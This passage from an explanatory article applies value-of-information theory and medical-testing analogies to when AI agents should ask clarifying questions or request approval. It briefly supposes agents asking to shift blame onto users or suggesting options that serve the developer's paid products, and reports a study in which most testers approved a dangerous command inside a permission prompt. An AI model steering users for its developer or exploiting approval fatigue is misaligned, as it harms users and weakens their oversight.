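3. The expected value after an answer is therefore at least as high as the expected utility now of every fixed action, including the best one. That last figure is V(b).

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of the theorem in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds earlier versions in Savage's work of 1954 and in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

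A graph of V against p shows the same result. In the original example, with only two readings, V is 0 until p reaches 0.90 and then rises in a straight line to 10 minutes at p = 1. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. At p = 0.8, the user's answer moves p to either 0.99 or 0.17. The line between those two points on the graph is at 6.7 minutes when p = 0.8, while the graph is at 0, so the answer is worth 6.7 minutes. The argument also holds with more actions, because the expected utility of each action is a straight line and the maximum of several straight lines is convex. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input.

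The gap disappears if one action is best after every possible answer, however much the agent would learn from the question.

The same definition gives the asking thresholds. With two readings, V(b) is 0 below the action threshold and the expected utility of deleting above it, so setting the value of information equal to c gives the two equations solved in the previous section. Böttcher and Felder derive the medical thresholds this way. They assume that the decision-maker always follows the result, so their value of information can be negative. In the records example, it is −3.1 minutes at p = 0.1. For an agent that can ignore the answer, it is 0 instead. The thresholds are the same in both cases because they lie where the value equals c, which is not negative.

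### Conditions for the proof

The proof assumes that asking doesn't change which actions are available to the agent or what their consequences are. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Similarly, an agent that asks about a flight may find that the cheap seats have gone by the time the user replies.

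An answer can also give the agent permission, which adds to its options instead of changing its beliefs. Tang and colleagues keep a separate record of what the user has authorised, and only verified consent or its withdrawal can change that record.

The agent must also update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. An agent that takes every answer at face value loses 3.1 minutes on average at p = 0.1, even if asking takes no time. Skyrms adds that the agent must be sure in advance that it will reason properly. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into believing the opposite of what an experiment shows has good reason to avoid the experiment.

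The user's reply need not be a clear yes or no. Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for vaguer kinds of learning, as long as the agent's current probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have later. An LLM agent may not meet this condition. Dong and colleagues have the model re-estimate its probabilities after each simulated answer instead of calculating them by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives deletion a probability of 0.80 now and 0.95 after either answer. In the two-reading example, the question's calculated value would be 5 minutes, although the agent learns nothing from the answer.

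LLM agents also rarely choose from a fixed list of actions. They generate a few candidates, which could happen to be worse after the answer than before it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, put a limit on this loss. Suppose an agent generates K candidates independently, each with a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best action, and all utilities lie within a range of D. If the agent picks the best candidate, its expected shortfall is at most

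ε + (D − ε) × δ^K

With D = 100 minutes, ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, this limit is about 21 minutes for one candidate and about 1 minute for five. Asking a free question is sure to help on average if the answer would improve the best possible decision by more than the limit.

The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world as well as a cause of its effects. Skyrms describes an experimenter who puts $1 million in a closed box only if a test predicts that the subject will take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential decision theorist might refuse a free look inside, because after looking he would take the $1,000 too, whatever he saw, and taking it is a sign that the box is empty. The records do not raise this problem, because the agent's choice is not evidence of what the user wants. The theorem also does not cover two parties who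 react to each other's information, which can leave them worse off.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain instead. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

entropy = −Σ b(θ) × log2 b(θ)

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about the user's intent. It is 2 bits when four intents are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true intent. An agent with this reward gains from becoming more certain, even if its action doesn't improve.

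Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alex before this afternoon's meeting. The user is equally likely to mean any of four meetings, but the agent should send the contract now whichever one it is. Two people in the address book are called Alex. The user means the client with probability 0.95, and sending the contract to the wrong person would waste 100 minutes. The user is equally likely to want a PDF or a Word file, and sending the wrong format would waste 1 minute. The uncertainties are independent, the losses are additive, and the user always answers any question correctly.

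| Question | Information gain about the intent | Information gain about the right action | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which meeting? | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 minutes |
| Which Alex? | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 5 minutes |
| PDF or Word? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 minutes |

An agent that maximises information gain about the intent would ask the useless question about the meeting. The question about Alex is worth 5 minutes because it removes a 5% chance of losing 100 minutes. If each question takes 2 minutes, only the one about Alex is worth asking.

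Measuring uncertainty about the action instead of the intent solves part of the problem. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for choosing an LLM's clarifying questions, has models draft several answers to the user's request, groups the drafts by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Readings that lead to the same answer no longer count as uncertainty. In the contract example, this measure would score the meeting question zero, but it would still rank the question about the file format above the one about Alex, because it doesn't account for the size of the losses.

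Information gain has an advantage when nobody can say how bad each mistake would be, since it needs only probabilities. An agent might also reasonably use it to learn about a user whose future requests it cannot predict.

### Choosing among several questions

The simplest rule is to calculate the value of each question, subtract the burden of asking it, and ask the question with the highest positive result. After each answer, the agent updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation until no question is worth asking. Dong and colleagues use this rule. The agent looks only one step ahead, because it values each question as though it would act right after the answer.

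Suppose the three-way question in the three-intent example takes 4 minutes because it needs more explanation, while a yes-or-no question takes 2. The three-way question then has a net value of 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.6 minutes for asking only whether the user wants everything deleted. An agent following the one-step rule therefore asks the three-way question.

But the agent could start with the yes-or-no question and, after a "no", ask whether to strip the personal details. It would need the second question 40% of the time, so the questions would take 2.8 minutes on average, and the agent would still learn everything it needs. The net value of this plan is 7.6 − 2.8 = 4.8 minutes. The one-step rule misses this plan because it treats the yes-or-no question as the last one. Heckerman and colleagues point out that the rule contradicts itself, since it assumes that the agent will act after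 one answer but then allows the agent to ask again.

### Questions that help only together

The one-step rule can also stop an agent from asking at all. Suppose the agent has selected the records of all customers who have not ordered for a year, and can only delete the whole batch or leave it. Deletion is right only if "get rid of" means delete and "old" means a year without an order. Each is independently true with probability 0.8. B and H are still 10 and 90 minutes, and users always answer correctly.

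The probability that deletion is right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A "yes" to either question raises it to 0.80, which is still below the action threshold of 0.90, and a "no" rules deletion out. Neither answer alone can change what the agent does, so each question on its own is worth nothing. With both answers, the agent can safely delete the records 64% of the time, for an average gain of 6.4 minutes. If it asks the second question only after a "yes" to the first, asking takes 3.6 minutes on average, which leaves a net value of 2.8 minutes. Under the one-step rule, each question has a net value of −2 minutes, so the agent asks neither and leaves the records alone.

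Sometimes the agent can put both questions in one message. If this takes 3 minutes because it interrupts the user only once, the net value is 3.4. The one-step rule would then lead to the right choice, provided the combined message was among the candidates.

Two answers about the same fact can also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives an example in which two labels are equally likely and a decision-maker gains 1 for choosing the right one, loses 3 for choosing the wrong one and gets 0 for not choosing. One signal that is right three-quarters of the time has no value, because acting on it gains 0.75 and loses 0.75 on average. Two such signals with independent errors agree five times in eight. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time and acting on them gains 0.6 on average, so the pair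 is worth 5/8 × 0.6 = 0.375.

The irreversible deletion in the previous section, with H at 990 minutes, works the same way. At p = 0.8, one quick question was useless because a "delete" answer left the probability just below the action threshold. Two "delete" answers would raise it to 0.999. Asking a second quick question after a first "delete" has a net value of 3.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 for the single careful question. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a user who misunderstood the first question may well misunderstand the second. If the second answer always repeated the first, it would add nothing.

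These examples violate diminishing returns, the property that each extra observation adds less than it would have added earlier. Krause and Guestrin note that when this property holds, choosing one observation at a time achieves at least about 63% of the value of the best set of the same size. This guarantee does not apply to the value of information. Information gain does have diminishing returns if the answers are independent once the intent is known. In the example with two meanings to settle, each question has an information gain of 0.72 bits, so an agent that used information gain and ignored the stakes might ask both questions and do better than one that calculated the value of each question separately.

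Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a given set of observations is, in general, as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and that choosing the best set can be harder still. The arithmetic is manageable with few questions, but an LLM agent may need to run its model for every simulated answer. For five yes-or-no questions, looking one step ahead requires 10 simulated answers, and looking two steps ahead requires another 80. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look only one step ahead, and acknowledge that this is short-sighted.

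Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise for when no single question is worth the time it takes. The agent ranks the questions by net value and evaluates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than the time it takes, the agent asks the first question and then recalculates. The two questions about the records are together worth 6.4 minutes and take 4, so the agent would ask the first one. The method can still miss a useful pair if the ranking puts several time-consuming questions between the two.

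The loss from looking only one step ahead depends on the task. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which this shortcut did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. That result is encouraging for problems where single findings are often informative, but it is weak evidence about requests where the right action depends on several details at once.

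## What harm can a test or a question do?

In the records example, a question takes 2 minutes and one answer in twenty is wrong. Real questions can be more burdensome or produce worse answers, because asking, like medical testing, does harm in several ways. The table matches each harm of testing with a similar harm of asking and shows where each appears in the formulas.

| Harm of a test | Harm of a question | Where it belongs |
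|---|---|---|
| Complications | Interruption | c |
| Delay in treatment | Idle time while the agent waits | c, or a separate loss if waiting hurts only when acting is right |
| False positive | Misread or careless answer | Accuracy of the answer |
| Cascade of follow-up tests | Chain of further questions | c |
| Alert fatigue | Approval without reading | Accuracy of later answers, and so c for earlier questions |
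| Test ordered to avoid blame | Question that shifts responsibility | Outside the formulas |
| Loss of the patient's privacy | Loss of the user's or a third party's privacy | c if only the user loses, otherwise outside |
| Discovery of something nobody was looking for | Suggestion of an option the user had not considered | Outside the formulas |

### Brain biopsy in suspected herpes encephalitis

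Herpes simplex encephalitis is a rare, often fatal viral infection of the brain. Around 1980, a doctor who suspected it could give the antiviral drug vidarabine, wait, or order a biopsy, in which a surgeon removes a small piece of brain for testing. Barza and Pauker compared these options in *The Decision to Biopsy, Treat, or Wait in Suspected Herpes Encephalitis* (1980), and the harm of the biopsy was a major factor in their analysis.

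Later data allow a rough reconstruction. *Live brain biopsy during CSF shunt surgery* pools 18 articles on brain biopsies for conditions other than tumours. Of the diagnostic biopsies, 5.5% led to complications and 0.9% to death. In *Vidarabine versus acyclovir therapy in herpes simplex encephalitis* (1986), Whitley, Alford and colleagues randomly assigned 208 biopsied patients to vidarabine or a newer drug, acyclovir. Biopsy confirmed herpes simplex encephalitis in 33%. Among these patients, 54% on vidarabine died, compared with 28% on acyclovir.

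For illustration, suppose that 70% of untreated patients die, and that side effects kill 3% of patients who take vidarabine without having the disease and 0.5% of those who take acyclovir. B, H and c are then all in percentage points of survival, and c includes only deaths from the test. The figures in the table are for a perfectly accurate biopsy.

| Drug | Test | B | H | c | Range of probabilities where testing is best |
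|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidarabine | Biopsy | 16 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| Acyclovir | Biopsy | 42 | 0.5 | 0.9 | None |
| Acyclovir | Spinal-fluid test | 42 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 to 0.38 |

If the treatment is vidarabine, a patient with a 33% chance of herpes simplex encephalitis should have the biopsy. Only the risk of the operation limits the range of probabilities at which a biopsy is worth doing, at both ends, since a harmless and perfect test would be worth doing at any probability between 0 and 1. If the treatment is acyclovir, the biopsy is more dangerous than the unnecessary treatment it would prevent, so the doctor should treat without it. *To Biopsy or Not to Biopsy in suspected Herpes Simplex Encephalitis* (Sawyer, Ellner and Ransohoff, 1988) also slightly favoured treating most patients with acyclovir straight away.

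The spinal-fluid test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies viral DNA until a laboratory can detect it. *Diagnosis of herpes simplex encephalitis* (1995) compared PCR with biopsy. PCR was positive in 53 of 54 patients with proven disease and in 3 of 47 whose brain tissue grew no virus. Doctors usually need a sample of spinal fluid anyway, so the added risk in the table is zero. PCR has since replaced biopsy as the standard for diagnosis, although *Clinical management of herpes simplex virus infections* warns that its accuracy varies considerably between laboratories.

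Even a safe test can do harm through a wrong result. If the probability of disease before the test is above 0.38, a negative PCR should not stop treatment, because missing a case lowers the chance of survival by 42 percentage points. In *Use of the polymerase chain reaction*, Tebas, Nease and Storch (1998) modelled patients with only a 5% chance of the disease and assumed the test would miss 4% of cases. They still found treating everyone slightly better than relying on the test. With the value of B used here, that would be right only if the drug's harm were below 0.09 percentage points. In their model, relying on the test was better if doctors who treated without it sometimes stopped the drug too early, or if a negative result led to a better diagnosis of another condition.

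A formula with only two states leaves out that last benefit. *Diseases that mimic herpes simplex encephalitis* (1989) describes 432 patients who had a biopsy for suspected herpes encephalitis. Biopsy confirmed herpes encephalitis in 45% of them, but 9% had a different, treatable disease. Sawyer and colleagues still recommended biopsy for patients with low glucose in the spinal fluid, to look for such diseases. However, in *Clinical impact and safety of brain biopsy*, a more recent study of unexplained neurological disorders, 28% of biopsies produced no diagnosis, so the assumption of perfect accuracy is generous.

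### Interruption and idle time

A question takes attention away from other work, though it rarely injures anyone. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) reports on ten people who played a game with PEARL, an AI helper that offered advice after each move. Four of them named its interruptions as a drawback, and several of those who complained liked the same kind of help when they asked for it. PEARL gave advice, so the finding applies only indirectly to questions.

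*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Two professional annotators compared pairs of simulated conversations, including 60 pairs in which both conversations had the same number of questions. An LLM had already scored each question for how hard it was to read and whether it was worth asking. When the annotators judged one conversation more tiring, it was the one with the worse scores 75% of the time. The score for whether questions were worth asking predicted their choice almost as well on its own (74%), but the number of words in the questions predicted it little better than chance (57%).

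A fixed c therefore understates the harm of needless questions. An agent that asks for something it could have looked up gains little from the answer and annoys the user more. But the annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions may find other things tiring.

Delay is harder to classify, because it often does harm only if acting would have been right. In tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, almost every untreated patient dies, and growing the bacteria in a laboratory takes too long to guide the first decision. Delay therefore harms patients who have the disease far more than those who do not. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of adults with HIV in which clinicians' treatment thresholds ranged from 51% for a very stable patient to 0% for a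 very unstable one.

Waiting for a reply may also waste time. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this meant users could not start a large task and walk away.

Suppose any deletion of the customer records has to be done before an audit, and waiting for the user's reply loses 5 minutes if the user wants deletion and nothing otherwise. This adds p × 5 minutes to the expected loss from asking, so asking is best when p is between 0.72 and 0.92. A designer who instead added the full 5 minutes to c would get a range of 0.82 to 0.91. At p = 0.8, the designer's agent would leave the records alone, although asking would reduce the average loss by 0.7 minutes.

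### How reliable are users' answers?

Several studies of online shopping have measured how often people answer a system's questions correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), participants read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to find the product by asking whether various terms were relevant to it, and participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the description. The system used the correct answers for the first group of 53 people, even when they made mistakes, and used the answers people actually gave for the second group of 48.

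*Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) report similar studies with 26 and 21 paid workers. The last two columns below apply all these error rates to the customer records, with B, H and c unchanged. If the user is unsure, the agent does what it would have done without asking.

| Source of the error rates | Correct | Not sure | Wrong | Asking window | Net value of asking at p = 0.8 |
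|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.31 to 0.97 | 5.3 minutes |
| Original example | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.46 to 0.97 | 4.7 minutes |
| Zou and colleagues, second group | 78% | 10% | 12% | 0.69 to 0.96 | 2.1 minutes |
| *Learning to Ask* | 77% | 11% | 12% | 0.69 to 0.95 | 2.0 minutes |
| Zou and colleagues, first group | 73% | 10% | 17% | 0.77 to 0.94 | 0.7 minutes |

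Whether the agent should ask depends on which study's figures are used. At p = 0.6, it should ask if its users are as reliable as the participants in the first row, and leave the records alone if they are like those in any of the last three. None of these figures transfers directly to agents, because the participants were recalling a product that someone had assigned to them, and people may know their own wishes better than they remember an assigned product.

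Much of the error came from the questions themselves. Zou and colleagues found that a few questions almost always received wrong answers, perhaps because they were ambiguous, so an agent may gain more by rewording a bad question than by finding a more careful user. Quick replies were also wrong more often than slow ones, and the median reply took only about 5 seconds.

A single accuracy figure can't describe some replies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates six kinds of user. Only one answers precisely, and the others are vague, wander off the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to answer. A refusal takes up the user's time and gives the agent no information, while a contradictory answer may leave the agent more uncertain than before.

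### Cascades and chains

A medical test can also turn up something unrelated to the reason for doing it, which then leads to a cascade of further tests. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, surveyed 376 American internists, 99% of whom had seen such a cascade. Most had seen one lead to a new invasive test (77%) or a hospital stay (51%) for a patient. Most (87%) also reported harm to their patients, most often psychological harm (68%), the burden of treatment (65%) or expense (58%), and 16% reported physical harm.

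Cascades can also be useful, and 91% of the doctors had seen one uncover something important that they could act on. But 31% saw fruitless cascades at least monthly, while 15% saw useful ones that often. The survey relies on doctors' memories, and fewer than half of those eligible replied. Estimating c also requires the chance that a given test will cause each harm, but the survey gives the share of doctors who had seen that harm.

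A question can likewise lead to more questions. If the user asks what "archive" means, or gives an answer that raises a new doubt, the exchange takes longer than the first 2 minutes. If each question has a 50% chance of requiring another of the same length, the expected total is 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes, and the asking window shrinks from 0.46–0.97 to 0.61–0.95. Only follow-ups that the agent cannot avoid belong in c, since it can skip any others that are not worth the time.

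Wrong answers can lead a system to ask more questions. In the study by Zou and colleagues, the group whose mistakes the system ignored answered 11 questions per product on average, and the group whose mistakes it used answered 21. The share of people who stopped because they were tired was 14% in the first group and 34% in the second. The groups were made up of different people, but the likely explanation is that wrong answers pushed the right product down the list, and the system needed more questions to recover. Wrong answers thus raise c as well as lowering accuracy.

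Later questions may also be less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that when agents could ask unlimited questions, those after the third had about half the average benefit relative to the burden they imposed. The users were simulated, so this result reflects how much the answers improved the work, not how tired users became.

### Approval fatigue

Hospital software warns doctors and nurses about drug interactions, overdue checks and abnormal readings, and staff who receive too many warnings begin to ignore them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Staff may have too much to process, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly.

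*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff switched alarms off. Alerts can also come at the wrong time. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for something else.

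Permission prompts from agents can have the same effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told the program not to ask again about commands, much as the hospital staff silenced their alarms.

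A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most prompts. The testers were also not risking their own files, and people protecting their own work might read prompts more carefully. Still, even testers who had seen few prompts rarely refused, so fatigue explains only part of the low refusal rate.

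In the formulas, a user who approves everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity. Suppose the agent shows an approval prompt before deleting the customer records, and users always approve a deletion they want. Whatever the value of p, the prompt is worth at most 1.5 minutes if users refuse an unwanted deletion 17% of the time, and at most 27 seconds if they refuse it 5% of the time.

Answers to clarifying questions may become less accurate in the same way if users answer too many of them. Suppose accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 1 percentage point with each question in a session. At p = 0.8, each point lost reduces the value of an answer about the records by 0.26 minutes. The last column gives the cost that would have the same effect at p = 0.8 if accuracy stayed at 95%.

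| Question number | Accuracy | Asking window | Net value at p = 0.8 | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.46 to 0.97 | 4.7 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 0.61 to 0.96 | 3.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 11 | 85% | 0.70 to 0.96 | 2.1 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.8 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| 21 | 75% | 0.82 to 0.94 | −0.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

By the twenty-first question, the agent should no longer ask at p = 0.8, although the question still takes only 2 minutes. Earlier questions cause part of the loss. If the agent asks ten trivial questions before the one about the records, each of them loses the user an extra 0.26 minutes, or 16 seconds, through reduced accuracy later. That loss should be counted in c for the trivial questions, whether the same agent or another one asked them. Dong and colleagues leave it out because they subtract the same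 c for every question.

The steady decline is an assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same throughout a conversation, even though many conversations ran to more than ten questions. Their questions had varied answers, whereas the right response to a permission prompt is nearly always "yes", so users may learn to give it without reading the prompt. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits, which suggests they still pay attention when the answer is open, though there is also more in a plan to disagree with.

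### Blame, privacy and new options

Some tests protect the doctor more than the patient. Of the internists who had followed up their most recent incidental finding, 31% told Ganguli and colleagues that they did so partly because they worried about being sued. A company can similarly have its agent ask for approval so that the user is responsible if something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that permission prompts place the burden of review on users.

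In the formulas, B, H and c are gains and losses for the user, so the company's protection from blame is not included. Suppose the company nevertheless adds a loss of 200 minutes for each wrong deletion the agent makes without asking, but none for a wrong deletion the user confirmed. The upper asking threshold rises from 0.97 to 0.99. At p = 0.98, the agent will then ask when it should act, which leaves the user 0.8 minutes worse off on average for the company's benefit.

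A question or its answer can reveal private information. An agent that asks in a shared channel whether to delete a particular customer's records reveals the customer's name to everyone who reads the channel. If a disclosure harms only the user, and the user can say how much time they would give up to avoid it, that harm belongs in c. Harm to the customer should not be included in c, because the user's utility does not measure it and the customer has not agreed to the exchange.

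Measures that reduce the burden of questions can increase this risk. One of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested stores every reply word for word during a session and checks new questions against the record. This reduced the burden on users by 13% compared with an agent under the same limit on questions, but it also keeps sensitive answers in storage after they have served their purpose.

A question can also change what the user wants. A user who only wanted the old records out of sight may decide, once the agent offers permanent deletion, that it sounds tidier. The formulas treat the user's intent as fixed, so they cannot be used to tell whether the agent has discovered a preference or created one. The new option may be an improvement, as when a biopsy reveals a treatable disease that nobody suspected. It may also benefit someone else, for example if the agent's developer sells storage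 and the question mentions only paid archives.

### When asking is a benefit in itself

Boyles and colleagues point out that confirming a diagnosis has value even when it does not change the treatment. A patient who is confident in the diagnosis may be more willing to complete a long and unpleasant course of drugs, and may trust the doctor more. Asking a question can have similar benefits, which a designer could subtract from c. Questions can also help users work out what they want by making them compare options they had not thought through.

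Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect of questions on 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation and half answered none. Those who answered questions felt better understood (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied. They also asked for changes based on personal preference less often (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%). Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

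Participants who had answered questions checked the recommendations less carefully, spending 55 seconds on each, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. Among those who had answered questions, acceptance was 60% when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned another topic.

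Feeling understood seems to have made people less watchful, even about requirements the questions had not settled. But the recommendations also followed the preferences participants had just expressed, so the study cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

This harm belongs in c, because it arises even when the user's answer is correct. Suppose one in ten of an agent's results contains an error that loses the user 30 minutes if missed. A rise of 13 percentage points in acceptance then adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 30, or about 0.4 minutes, to c, which roughly cancels the 26 seconds saved on reviewing. If a missed error loses the user 300 minutes, the rise adds 3.9 minutes to c, which removes most of the 4.7 minutes that the question about the records was worth at p = 0.8.

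## When should the question come, and what should be tried first?

A question helps more if the answer arrives while it can still change the work. It also does less harm if the agent first tries sources of information that are easier to consult. Doctors also have to decide what to try first when several tests exist for one disease.

### Two tests in a row

Böttcher and Felder compare two rules for combining tests. Under the "all positive" rule, the doctor treats only if every test is positive, so testing stops at the first negative result. Under the "any positive" rule, one positive result is enough for treatment, so the doctor orders another test only after a negative one. If the errors of two tests are independent, their combined accuracy is

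all positive: sensitivity = Se1 × Se2; specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

any positive: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2); specificity = Sp1 × Sp2

Swapping the two tests leaves these figures unchanged, so the order has no effect on the value of the information. It does affect the expected cost, because the doctor always pays for the first test but only sometimes for the second:

expected cost under "all positive" = c1 + P(first test positive) × c2

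In the irreversible deletion example, the agent can ask a quick question (2 minutes, 95% accurate) and a careful one (4 minutes, 99% accurate). If it deletes the records only after hearing "delete" twice, the two answers together are worth 7.4 minutes at p = 0.8, in either order. Asking takes 5.1 minutes on average if the quick question comes first and 5.6 if the careful one does. In general, the agent should start with the question that takes the least time relative to its chance of ending the sequence. Here that ratio is 2/0.23, or 8.7, for the quick question and 4/0.21, or 19, for the careful one.

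The best order can depend on the rule. Böttcher and Felder analyse two blood markers for prostate cancer, assuming that they cost the same. The first, based on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.40. The second, called hK2, has a sensitivity of 0.51 and a specificity of 0.78. With a treatment threshold of 0.26, the best plan changes as the disease becomes more likely:

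| Probability of cancer | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.12 to 0.27 | hK2, then PSA if positive; treat if both are positive |
| 0.27 to 0.44 | PSA alone |
| 0.44 to 0.63 | PSA, then hK2 if negative; treat if either is positive |
| Above 0.63 | Treat without testing |

When cancer is unlikely, the main danger is unnecessary treatment, so the doctor should require two positive results. hK2 comes first because it gives fewer positive results, so fewer patients need the second test. When cancer is likely, the main danger is a missed case, and PSA comes first because it gives fewer negative results. An agent about to do something irreversible is in a similar position to the doctor in the second row, and should require two sources to agree.

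### Searching before asking

An agent that lacks information need not ask the user first. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analyses 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for agents. The missing information concerned the outside world, such as the state of a system or a company's policy, in 89.1% of the steps, and had to come from the user in only 10.9%. These shares do not reflect how much each piece of information mattered, and customer service depends unusually heavily on databases and written policies. Even so, an agent that asked the user about every doubt would ask many questions that a tool could answer.

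Some information about the user's wishes is also on file. Suppose that searching the company's email takes the equivalent of half a minute of the user's time and has a 40% chance of turning up a clear instruction about the customer records. An agent that searches first and asks only if the search fails uses 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7 minutes on average, compared with 2 minutes for asking at once. If the instruction is as reliable as the user's answer, the agent should search first whenever the search takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time for asking, which here is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes. An old email may be out of date, though, and the agent would then be acting on something the user no longer wants.

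A failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be there. Wang and colleagues include this in a mathematical model, which they illustrate with agents that each make one purchase for the same manager. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search earlier orders, do work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

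Let r be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

r × s × (1 − s)^k / [1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k]

In the paper's numerical example, r is 0.6 and s is 0.5. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1, while the cost of interrupting the manager varies. The manager is available half the time, and the agent has no other work to do.

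| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving from another search once a question is open | Highest interruption cost at which to ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | 46.1 |

The agent needs two thresholds, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after it has asked. A successful search after asking avoids a loss of 3, made up of 1 for the answer and 2 for an average wait of two periods. Another search is worthwhile as long as 3 times its chance of success exceeds 0.1, so the agent should stop searching after five failures.

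Before the agent asks, a successful search also makes the interruption unnecessary, so the first threshold depends on the penalty for interrupting. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. With a penalty of 8, it should ask after three failed searches, and with a penalty of 60, only after six, one more than it would tolerate with a question already open. In Böttcher and Felder's sequences, the second test waits for the result of the first, but an agent can search while it waits for an answer, so asking immediately can be best even when a search is likely to help.

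### Why other work can favour asking sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask when it still has useful work to do than when it is stuck. In their example, delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. The records contain the requirement with probability 0.5, and a single search shows whether they do.

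An agent with no other work should check the earlier orders before asking the manager, because searching first costs 3.1 on average and asking first costs 3.3. If the agent still has one period of other work, such as calculating delivery charges, it should ask straight away, because asking first then costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.60. The agent can do that work while the manager answers, whereas a search takes up the agent's own time and postpones the work.

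The saving is only about 1%, but the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The result also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the software makes the agent stop searching once it has asked, searching first is again better. Letting agents withdraw questions thus lowers the total cost in this example but gives the manager more to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

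### Several agents and one person

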